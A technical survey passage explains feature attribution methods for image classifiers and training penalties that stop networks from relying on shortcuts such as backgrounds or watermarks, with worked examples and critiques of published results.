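$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

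The bird adds 1 to the score if it comes first and 3 if it comes after the water, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. The water's Shapley value is also 2. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's.

An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of regions, and 32 regions have more than four billion combinations. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, estimates the values instead. Dembinsky and colleagues divide each picture into about 32 patches of similar colour, called superpixels, and run the network on 512 combinations. LIME, a related method, also hides random sets of superpixels, then fits a linear formula to the resulting scores and uses the formula's coefficients as attributions.

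All these methods have to replace the hidden regions with something, so Jain and colleagues' finding that convolutional networks react to blacked-out patches also applies here.

| Method | Bird | Water | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Score of each region alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |

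None of these rows is wrong. The interaction belongs to neither region alone, so each method needs a convention for dividing it. Requiring the contributions to sum to 4 doesn't determine the split, since 3 and 1 also sum to 4. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also differ. If the interaction were $2a^2b$, the picture would still score 4 and the Shapley values would still be 2 and 2, but integrated gradients would give the bird 2.33 and the water 1.67.

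The choice matters when checking for shortcuts. The bottom row credits the waterbird with 1, which is what it will score on land. A map that credits the bird with 2 or 3 makes the network look less dependent on water than it is.

### Passing the score through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score at the output and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Let $z_{ij}$ be the amount that unit $i$ contributes to the input of unit $j$ in the next layer, which is the activation of $i$ times the weight between them. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the rule known as LRP-ε gives unit $i$ a share in proportion to $z_{ij}$:

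$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\sum_k z_{kj}\right)}\,R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each layer's relevance adds up to the original score, apart from what $\varepsilon$ and the network's constant terms absorb. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In a ReLU network without constant terms, LRP-ε gives the same map as gradient times input when $\varepsilon$ is zero.

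Another rule, LRP-αβ, treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 3 from the bird and −1 from the water. LRP-ε passes back 3 to the bird and −1 to the water. LRP-αβ passes back 4 and −2 when $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, or 2 and 0 when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. All three results sum to 2, but only the first two show that the water counted against the label.

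Contextual decomposition works in the forward direction. The user first chooses a region, and the method splits every value in the network into a part $u$ that comes from the region and a part $v$ that comes from the rest of the picture. At the input, $u$ contains the region's pixels and zeros elsewhere, while $v$ contains the remaining pixels. A layer with weights $W$ and constant term $c$ multiplies each part by the weights and divides the constant in proportion to their sizes:

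$$u' = Wu + \frac{|Wu|}{|Wu| + |Wv|}\,c, \qquad v' = Wv + \frac{|Wv|}{|Wu| + |Wv|}\,c$$

At a ReLU, the region part goes through alone and the rest part receives whatever is left of the total:

$$u' = \text{ReLU}(u), \qquad v' = \text{ReLU}(u + v) - \text{ReLU}(u)$$

Max pooling normally keeps the largest value in a small neighbourhood. Here, it keeps both $u$ and $v$ from the position where their sum is largest. At the output, $u$ and $v$ add up exactly to the class score.

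The ReLU rule makes the split depend on which region the user selects. Suppose the bird contributes 3 to a ReLU's input and the water contributes −2, so the output is 1. If the user selects the bird, the split is 3 for the bird and −2 for the rest. If the user selects the water, the split is 0 for the water and 1 for the rest. The two parts of each split always sum to the output, but the values for separately selected regions may not, as with the bird's 3 and the water's 0 here.

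The rest of the picture affects $u$ only through the division of the constants and the choices made in pooling. The region's contribution therefore tends to be close to what the region would produce alone, and most of any interaction between the two is counted in the rest's contribution. Because the calculation takes a single forward pass and has usable gradients, it can also be used in an attribution penalty.

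### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer produces a set of feature maps, coarse grids that record where the network detected each learned feature. For class $c$ with score $y^c$, the weight of feature map $A^k$ is the average gradient of the score over its $Z$ positions, and the attribution map $M^c$ is the weighted sum with negative values removed:

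$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad M^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\right)$$

For a ResNet-50 and a picture 224 pixels wide, Grad-CAM produces a grid of only 7 by 7 values, which software enlarges to cover the picture. Because a ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps and applies one linear layer, the Grad-CAM values before the final ReLU sum to the class score apart from a constant. The ReLU discards evidence against the class, so the values after it no longer have this sum.

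A cell's position only roughly shows which pixels influenced it. By the last layer, each cell has combined information from a large part of the image, so a bright cell over the bird may contain evidence from the water around it. The grid is also so coarse that a small mark near the object is hard to separate from the object.

### Networks built to be additive

Some networks have a structure that makes the split exact. BagNet resembles a ResNet-50 but restricts how much of the picture each final feature can cover, typically to a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. It scores every patch separately and averages the results over the $P$ patches:

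$$f_c(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} s_c(x_p)$$

A patch's contribution is its score divided by $P$, and nothing outside the patch can change it. An interaction such as $2ab$ cannot arise between two regions too far apart to share a patch. BagNet therefore cannot use the arrangement of distant parts, such as a long neck in relation to a body. It can still rely on water to recognise waterbirds, but the water patches will then have positive scores. Patches on the bird's outline contain both bird and water, so their scores remain ambiguous.

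A B-cos network keeps the wide view of an ordinary network and changes the calculation in each unit. With $h$ the unit's input and $\hat{w}$ its weights scaled to length 1, the output is

$$\text{B-cos}(h; w) = |\cos(h, w)|^{B-1}\,\hat{w}^{\top}h$$

With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary linear unit. With $B = 2$ the unit responds strongly only to inputs that closely match the pattern in its weights, which pushes training towards weights that resemble the features they detect. For a given picture, the cosine factor is just a number, so every layer acts as a matrix. Multiplying these matrices gives one weight per pixel, and the weighted pixels add up to the score:

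$$f_c(x) = \sum_i W_{c,i}(x)\,x_i$$

However, the weights depend on the whole image. The example can be written as $(1+b)a + (1+a)b$, which gives contributions of 2 and 2, or as $(1+2b)a + b$, which gives 3 and 1. The architecture of a B-cos network determines which split it uses, but removing the water would still change the weights on the bird. So even if the contributions add up exactly to the output, the map may not predict the effect of editing the image.

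### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how well an attribution map agrees with the region a person would point to. The usual measure is attribution mass, the share of all attribution that falls inside the object mask. Dembinsky and colleagues call it Importance Mass. With $E$ the set of pixels in the mask and $\xi_i$ the attribution of pixel $i$, it is

$$\text{attribution mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in E}|\xi_i|}{\sum_i |\xi_i|}$$

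The object's size distorts this measure. If attribution were spread evenly, an object covering 20% of the picture would receive a mass of 20%, and one twice as large would receive 40%. *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning* (2022) corrects for this with a measure that equals zero when the attribution is even. The formula also uses absolute values, so water that counts against the predicted label adds as much to the background's share as water that supports it.

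Faithfulness, which Dembinsky and colleagues call fidelity, is how well the map reflects what the model's output depends on. A common test replaces pixels in order of their attribution, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up. With a faithful map, the prediction should change early in the first run and late in the second. Dembinsky and colleagues summarise the two runs with the Decaying Degradation Score:

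$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3$$

$M_i$ is 1 if the original prediction stays the same through the first $i$ steps when the most relevant pixels are replaced first, and 0 if it doesn't. $L_i$ is defined the same way, but with the least relevant pixels replaced first. Each step replaces 5% of the pixels, so there are 20 steps. The early steps count most, with a weight of 1 for the first and only 0.17 for the tenth. The score also depends on what replaces the pixels.

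The two properties can conflict. If a network classifies clothes by a coloured patch in the corner, a faithful map highlights the patch and has an attribution mass near zero. A map that highlights the garment is plausible but wrong about the network. High plausibility is evidence that the network uses the relevant region only when the map is also faithful.

Another way to test faithfulness is to compare two networks on the same pictures, which rules out object size as an explanation. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) describes two classifiers trained on pictures of objects pasted onto scenes, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object classifier to random guessing but did not lower the scene classifier's accuracy. A faithful method should therefore give the objects noticeably more attribution in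 the object classifier than in the scene classifier.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can expose a shortcut to someone who does not know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. In each experiment, they added one artificial shortcut to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

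To check that a network relied on the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the shortcut's class. They used networks whose predictions switched more than 85% of the time as shortcut networks. As normal networks, they used those whose predictions switched less than 10% of the time for every class and every shortcut.

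They then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The results are for hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, where the tag marked the pre-puberty class. The "ideal map" in the table highlights only the tag. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

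| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged pictures, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged pictures, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, both on tagged pictures | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, both on untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

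The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture and the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it for networks that didn't rely on it. On dog photographs, the normal network's plain gradient map was closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the shortcut network's was (0.71). A bright tag in a map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. With the blurred background, all four methods did poorly at indicating the shortcut.

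The bottom row covers a user who has only untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the maps give no warning of an unknown shortcut. The numbers alone don't fully support this, because three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for the two networks. However, a user normally has no clean network for comparison, and even with one, a difference between the two maps of an untagged picture would not reveal the tag.

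A study with 200 participants tested the practical effect. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad maps
- TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, such as stripes
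- a ranking of the training pictures with the most influence on the prediction

Participants who were not warned about shortcuts gave shortcut networks a median rating of 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, compared with 4 without explanations. The explanations made people more cautious, but 3 is still the middle of the scale. When Adebayo and colleagues told participants about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2 with TCAV and stayed at 3 with SmoothGrad. TCAV has an advantage here because it directly tests a named concept, but someone has to think of that concept first.

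### Attribution to conspicuous marks

A map may highlight a watermark simply because it is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* by training convolutional networks on three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it predicted the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. The third version had no watermarks.

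The networks trained on the informative watermark learned to use it. Their area under the curve was 0.92 on test pictures with the informative watermark, but 0.79 on those with the uninformative watermark and 0.86 on those with no watermark. Networks trained on the uninformative watermark scored 0.89 in all three tests.

Clark and colleagues then applied all the networks to the same test pictures with and without a watermark and compared five attribution methods: integrated gradients, LRP-ε, LRP-αβ, Gradient SHAP and Deconvolution. Gradient SHAP averages gradients over several random baselines, and Deconvolution passes signals back through the network while keeping only the positive ones. Their measure was the average attribution per pixel in the watermark's area divided by the average over the whole picture.

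This ratio was about 2 on pictures with the watermark and about 1 on pictures without it, whichever version of the data the network was trained on. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative during training explained only 2% or 3%. Networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most attribution. An edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network, also highlighted it.

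Inverting the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones, left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged. Yet for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now received less attribution than the same area without it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal in networks that had seen watermarks during training. A likely reason is that all three methods multiply by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline, which favours pixels with high values. Deconvolution has no such factor and showed no reversal. LRP-αβ showed none either, although it also uses pixel values, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

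A second experiment, which changed the lightness of entire pictures of animals and vehicles, had a similar result. When lightness predicted the label in training, the area under the curve fell from 0.97 to 0.64 once that link disappeared. But for every method except Deconvolution, the share of attribution given to lightness depended mainly on how light the test picture was.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends mostly on the test image and very little on what the network has learned. Their data more firmly support the narrower claim that these maps can't show whether a mark is informative. A network may have a legitimate reason to depend on an uninformative watermark, such as correcting for how the mark brightens the fur underneath. A watermark can also disturb a network trained without watermarks, and the area under the curve for those networks fell from 0.90 on clean pictures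 to 0.87 when half the pictures had watermarks. Some attribution to the mark could therefore be faithful in all three cases. The similarity to an edge filter and the colour-code result are harder to explain this way.

The correlation in the cat and dog experiment was also fairly weak, and the networks still classified many pictures well without the watermark. A stronger shortcut might produce a clearer difference between the maps.

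### When the shortcut is missing from the test picture

An attribution map for a test picture can only assign credit to what is in that picture. Bacha and George (2025) demonstrate this limit in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* with a ResNet-18 trained to classify sheep and cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep and left the test pictures unchanged. The network learned to use the square and often labelled sheep without it as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. The network made the error because the square was missing, which the map could not show.

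The corner could in principle have received attribution, because its lack of a square was informative. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, a missing watermark similarly suggested a cat, but the watermark's usual place received only about average attribution when the watermark was absent.

Bacha and George therefore trace the prediction back to regions of the training pictures, which they call training feature attribution. They first look for training pictures that affect the network in the same way as the test picture. With $z = (x, y)$ a training picture and its label, and $z'$ a test picture and its label, they compare the directions in which each would change the parameters $\theta$:

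$$S(z, z') = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; z),\ \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; z')\big)$$

A high score means that a training step on $z$ should also reduce the loss on $z'$. They then take the gradient of this score with respect to the pixels of the training picture:

$$\text{map} = \nabla_x\,S(z, z')$$

The result shows which parts of the training picture account for its influence. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square. The main demonstration uses a single test picture. In a further analysis, as the share of training pictures with the square increased, the square became more important in the maps and accuracy on sheep fell.

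They also tested the maps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For 1,000 pairs of training and test pictures, they kept only some of the training picture's pixels, took one training step on those and measured the change in loss on the test picture. Keeping the 20% of pixels with the highest influence lowered the loss by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08. The advantage was no longer statistically clear when they kept 70%. This suggests that the maps identify useful pixels, although a step on the complete picture lowered the loss by 0.22, more than any selection did.

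Training feature attribution can reveal a shortcut that is absent from the test data, but a person still has to judge whether the highlighted region should affect the prediction. The method also has the weaknesses of gradient maps, because its final step is a gradient map, which Bacha and George smooth with SmoothGrad.

### Background attribution and overfitting

People often treat attribution to the background as a sign that a network has overfitted, meaning it has learned accidental features of its training data. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with computer-generated pictures of 82 German traffic signs. In some datasets, each sign appeared in its most likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside or a warning about children in a town. In others, the surroundings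 were random. The datasets also differed in how much the camera angle varied.

They trained two sizes of ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, as well as ResNet-50. They then measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign, using Kernel SHAP, a sampling method for estimating Shapley values, on a grid of 7 by 7 regions. (The paper also describes the ratio with a different denominator, the absolute value of all attribution.)

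With a fixed frontal camera, the larger ConvNeXt had a share of 0.659 after training on random backgrounds and 0.633 after training on matching ones. The difference was in the same direction in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM. Background attribution therefore changed with the correlation in the training data, though the Kernel SHAP differences were small.

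Changing the task had a larger effect. When the larger ConvNeXt learned only triangular signs instead of all 82, its share on the same triangular test signs rose from 0.583 to 0.657. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network has to compare a sign with its background to recognise the sign's shape, which is unnecessary when all the signs have the same shape. The triangular task also had only 25 classes, so shape may not be the only reason. Looking at pixels just outside a sign to find its edge is sensible, but it is hard to tell from a map whether a network is doing this or using the countryside as a clue.

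The study does not support treating background attribution alone as evidence of overfitting. On test pictures with matching backgrounds, networks trained on matching backgrounds did consistently better than networks trained on random backgrounds. In 16 of 18 comparisons, however, accuracy was lowest when networks were trained on matching backgrounds and tested on random ones, so relying on the background reduced accuracy when the surroundings changed. Both effects were smaller than a tenth of a percentage point, since every network was more than 99% accurate. The signs were easy to recognise, and knowing whether the background was town or countryside could only narrow down the label, so these results are weak evidence about a dataset like Waterbirds, in which the background is almost enough to predict the label.

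## Penalising the input gradient on irrelevant regions

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced an attribution penalty based on the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. Earlier work had penalised the gradient on all inputs to improve accuracy on new data. The paper added a mask that limits the penalty to chosen pixels.

They chose the gradient partly because it is fast to compute. Training with a penalty means computing a new attribution for every image in every pass through the data. For small images of digits, LIME took about 1.5 seconds per image on a laptop, while the gradient took 0.000045 seconds.

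### The loss

The person setting the task supplies a mask $A$, in which $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ of image $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. With $\hat{y}_{nk}$ the probability that the network gives to class $k$ on image $n$, and $y_{nk}$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

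The first term is the usual classification loss, the second is the attribution penalty, and the third is weight decay, which keeps the parameters small. If an image has no mask, its row of $A$ is all zeros and it adds nothing to the penalty, so only some of the training images need masks.

The loss could also reward large gradients on the object. Ross and colleagues decided against this because the right size for those gradients is unknown. A network that is sure of its answer should have small gradients even on the object, since a slight change to the image should not alter the prediction.

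They also preferred a penalty to deleting the masked pixels. Masks drawn by people can be imprecise, and a penalty still lets the network use a masked pixel if it helps enough with classification. Deleting pixels would also require choosing what to replace them with.

The weight $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose by the usual method of comparing accuracy on held-out images. If those images contain the same shortcut as the training set, the most accurate network may be one that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the classification loss and the penalty are of similar size. In their tests, missing this balance by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger weight reduced the network to random guessing.

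### A model with two pixels

Consider a picture with two pixels, $x_1$ on the object and $x_2$ in an irrelevant region, and a model that gives the first of two classes the probability

$$p = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sum of the log probabilities is $\log p + \log(1-p)$. Its gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $w_2(1-2p)$, so the penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda_1$, is

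$$\big(w_2(1-2p)\big)^2$$

With $w_2 = 2$, the penalty is 2.56 at $p = 0.9$, but at $p = 0.5$ it is 0 for any $w_2$. Suppose the object pixel adds −2 to the score and the irrelevant pixel adds 2, so that $p = 0.5$. The penalty is then 0, even though setting the irrelevant pixel to zero would lower $p$ to 0.12.

The classification loss makes this gap less serious by moving most training pictures away from $p = 0.5$. As the model becomes more confident, the penalty approaches $w_2^2$. The gradient of the probability itself, $w_2\,p(1-p)$, has the opposite weakness because it almost vanishes for confident predictions. Ross and colleagues found that penalising log probabilities worked best.

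The penalty can also fall without any change in $w_2$. If $p$ drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the penalty falls from 2.56 to 1.44. With both pixels equal to 1 and $p = 0.9$, the penalty has a slope of 3.71 with respect to $w_2$ and 1.15 with respect to $w_1$. A training step on the penalty alone would therefore reduce $w_1$, the weight on the object, as well as $w_2$.

*Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) addresses this problem in networks that classify graphs instead of images. It divides the gradient on the irrelevant parts by the total gradient, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor does not lower the penalty. In the two-pixel model with squared gradients, the factor $(1-2p)$ cancels and the penalty becomes $w_2^2/(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, which depends only on the ratio of the two weights.

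### The original experiments

For their main image test, Ross and colleagues created Decoy MNIST by adding a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each picture in a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training pictures, the square's shade depended on the digit, from white for 0 to dark grey for 9, while in the test pictures it was random.

A small network with two hidden layers had 96% test accuracy when trained and tested on ordinary digits. On Decoy MNIST, its accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. Penalising the input gradient on the squares returned test accuracy to the level for ordinary digits.

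Another experiment used images of 5 by 5 pixels that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. After standard training, the network always used the corners. When Ross and colleagues penalised the gradient on the corners, the network learned the top-row rule instead. This took masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 masks were enough when every training batch included some images with masks.

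They also tried training without masks. They trained a network, marked the pixels in each image where the gradient was at least 67% of its maximum, and trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered the accuracy for ordinary digits, but after several more the network began to use some of the squares again. On real data, someone would still have to judge which of the resulting networks relies on the right evidence.

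Decoy MNIST favours the gradient penalty because the square covers only 2% of the picture and the mask fits it exactly. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) built a harder version in which a patch that reveals the label fills half of the picture and the digit fills the other half. The two halves swap places at random. Accuracy on the worst digit was 10.5% after standard training and 46.2% with the gradient penalty.

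### A gradient describes only one point

Suppose a network's score includes the term $\min(1, x_2)$, where $x_2$ is the brightness of an irrelevant patch and equals 2 in a training picture. The term is 1, and it stays at 1 if the patch becomes slightly brighter or darker. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is therefore 0, and so is the penalty. But removing the patch, which sets $x_2$ to 0, lowers the score by 1. If the term were multiplied by 10, removing the patch would lower the score by 10, and the penalty would still be 0.

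An ordinary network can produce such a term with one ReLU unit: $\min(1, x_2) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_2)$. Training can favour it, because using the patch lowers the classification loss and the penalty depends only on the slope at the training pictures. A function that is flat at those pictures and steep between them keeps both the loss and the penalty low.

Heo and colleagues produced this effect with a small network and points on a plane, where the vertical coordinate was irrelevant. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was vertical near each training point, as it should be, but curved elsewhere. Strong weight decay straightened it. They also proved that in Gaussian processes, a family of models that fit smooth functions to data, the output can still vary with the irrelevant input even if the gradient on that input is exactly zero at every training point, unless the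 whole function is very smooth. Weight decay makes a network smoother, but it also restricts what the network can learn from the object.

Their alternative is to train on changes to the masked pixels. In one version, IBP-Ex, each masked pixel may take any value in an interval. The method carries these intervals through the layers to find a range for each class score, then trains the network to give the right label even in the worst case. On the harder Decoy MNIST, IBP-Ex alone reached 47.6%, about the same as the gradient penalty, and combining the two reached 95.0%.

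The gradients may explain why the combination worked. The penalty made the gradient on the patch tiny, but it was still about a quarter as large as the gradient on the digit, so the penalty had flattened the response to both. With IBP-Ex, the ratio was only 0.05, but the gradient on the patch remained large in absolute terms.

### Searching for the steepest nearby gradient

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, respond to the problem of locality by penalising the largest gradient near each training picture. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". With $m$ equal to 1 on irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, the loss on one picture is

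$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon}\big\|m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi)\big\|$$

Here $\xi$ is a change to the picture, and the mask confines it to the irrelevant region. The search radius $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change.

In the example, the slope is 1 when $x_2$ is below 1 and 0 when it is above. A search that starts at 2 finds the nonzero slope only if its radius is greater than 1. Even then, training could move the bend. The term $\min(1, 2x_2)$ levels off at 0.5, so the search would need a radius greater than 1.5. The radius has to be 2 to cover every possible bend between the patch's current value and its removal.

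The same reasoning gives a guarantee. If the gradient on the masked pixels never exceeds $\delta^*$ within the radius, then any change $\xi$ to those pixels within the radius satisfies

$$|f(x + m \odot \xi) - f(x)| \le \delta^*\epsilon$$

Ghitu and colleagues state a looser bound, $\delta^*\epsilon(1 + \epsilon/2)$. Their proof assumes that bounding the gradient also bounds the second derivatives, which is false in general. For example, $\sin(100x)/100$ never has a slope above 1, but its second derivative reaches 100. The tighter bound follows directly from the mean value theorem, so the error does not undermine the case for the method. But the guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, and it covers only changes to the training images within the radius.

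Finding that maximum exactly is impractical. In a ReLU network, the gradient depends on which units are active, and each additional unit can double the number of combinations. Ghitu and colleagues therefore use three approximations:

- **Random search (Rand-R4)** samples changes to the masked pixels and keeps the largest result.
- **Step-by-step search (Adv-R4)** starts at the original picture and repeatedly moves the masked pixels in the direction that increases the result, staying within the radius.
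- **Interval bounds (Cert-R4)** give each masked pixel a range of values and calculate a range that must contain every possible gradient. The result is never too low, but it can be far too high, especially in large networks.

In the example, with a radius of 2, $x_2$ can lie anywhere from 0 to 4. One random sample has a one in four chance of landing below 1, where the slope is, and at least one of ten samples lands there 94% of the time. The interval method always includes this region. The step-by-step search never moves if it starts exactly at the picture, as the published formula specifies, because the gradient is 0 all around that point.

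The loss penalises the size of the gradient, but the published formulas for all three approximations measure how much the gradient changes from its value at the training picture. If the score contains $2x_2$, the gradient is 2 everywhere and the change is 0, so these formulas would not penalise the patch. Adding the original penalty at the training picture would solve this, because the size of the gradient at any nearby point is at most its size at the training picture plus the largest change.

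### Results by dataset

Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on a version of Decoy MNIST with small corner patches and on Decoy DERM, which adds coloured corner patches to pictures of skin lesions. They also used two datasets with unintended shortcuts. In ISIC, about half of the harmless skin lesions have a coloured sticker beside them. In the plant data, the irrelevant region is the growth medium around a leaf.

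The table gives worst-group accuracy. The best earlier method is the combination of IBP-Ex and the gradient penalty, except on Decoy DERM, where it is a penalty on gradients smoothed as in SmoothGrad. The last column, calculated from the reported accuracies, compares the best version of R4 with the best earlier method.

| Dataset | Standard training | Gradient penalty | Best earlier method | R4, random | R4, step by step | R4, intervals | Fewer errors |
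|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% | 56% |
| Decoy DERM | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.8% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% | 25% |
| ISIC | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% | 25% |
| Plant | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% | 26% |

Ghitu and colleagues claim that R4 consistently reduces test errors by 20% compared with the best earlier methods. For worst-group accuracy, the table supports this only if one picks the best version of R4 for each dataset after seeing the test results, because no single version achieves the reduction on every dataset. The interval method makes only 2% fewer errors than the best earlier method on ISIC, and the step-by-step search does worse than that method on both skin-image datasets.

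Some of the results also vary greatly between training runs. On the plant data, the standard deviation was 29 points for random search and 21 for the original gradient penalty. On ISIC, the interval method's standard deviation was 9 points, far more than its lead of 0.6 points. The evidence for the interval method is strongest on Decoy MNIST, where it leads by 6.6 points and the standard deviations are at most 2.

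They also tested a larger network, a pretrained ResNet-18, on pictures from Salient ImageNet, in which people have marked relevant and irrelevant regions. They measured relative core sensitivity, which is the relative foreground sensitivity of Moayeri and colleagues applied to these regions and multiplied by 100. It was 48.5 after standard training, 51.6 with the gradient penalty and 68.5 with the step-by-step search. The gradient penalty lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5%, whereas the step-by-step search left it at 99.1%. There is no result for the interval method on this network.

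### Costs

Each training step must calculate how changing each parameter would change the penalty. Since the penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, this requires second derivatives, $\partial^2 f/\partial\theta\,\partial x$, and an additional pass through the network. Heo and colleagues found that training on ISIC with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as standard training, and 3.5 times as long when the penalty was combined with IBP-Ex. The interval version of R4 needs bounds for both the forward and backward passes, which Ghitu and colleagues say take at most four times as much computation as the ordinary passes. This version also needs careful tuning to the network, and its accuracy fell quickly when they added or removed layers.

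*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that input gradients are often unstable or unfaithful in vision transformers, and recommends attribution methods that pass relevance through the layers instead.

The penalty weight also affects the results. When Heo and colleagues varied it from 5 to 1,000 on the harder Decoy MNIST, worst-group accuracy ranged from 21.5% to 36.2%. It was 46.2% in their main comparison, for which they had also tuned weight decay. They chose their settings on validation images in which the patch no longer matched the digit, which someone with only biased data could not do.

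Weight decay may account for much of the benefit in earlier work. Ghitu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the earlier methods hardly changed when they kept weight decay fixed and reduced the share of Decoy MNIST pictures with masks, but changed a lot when they varied the weight decay. On ISIC, they calculated how widely the gradient could vary when the masked pixels changed. With the gradient penalty, the range was 0.0017 on the masked pixels, and a similar calculation for the remaining pixels gave 0.002. After standard training, the figures were 0.42 and 0.45. The network trained with the penalty was therefore less responsive to the whole picture, including the lesion.

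Finally, *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes human masks as costly and potentially noisy, and trains a second network to produce masks instead. With R4, a fraction of the masks may be enough. As Ghitu and colleagues removed masks from Decoy MNIST, the interval method kept its worst-group accuracy until none were left.

Errors in the masks did more damage than missing masks. Ghitu and colleagues shrank, enlarged and moved the masks to imitate mistakes by people or software. Shrunken masks had little effect on R4, while enlarged masks did the most harm because they extended the penalty to the object.

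## Penalising region contributions and relevance maps

Other attribution penalties apply to each region's share of the class score instead of the score's gradient. These methods use the same kinds of mask as the gradient penalty but differ from one another in how they define a region's share.

### Penalising a contextual-decomposition score

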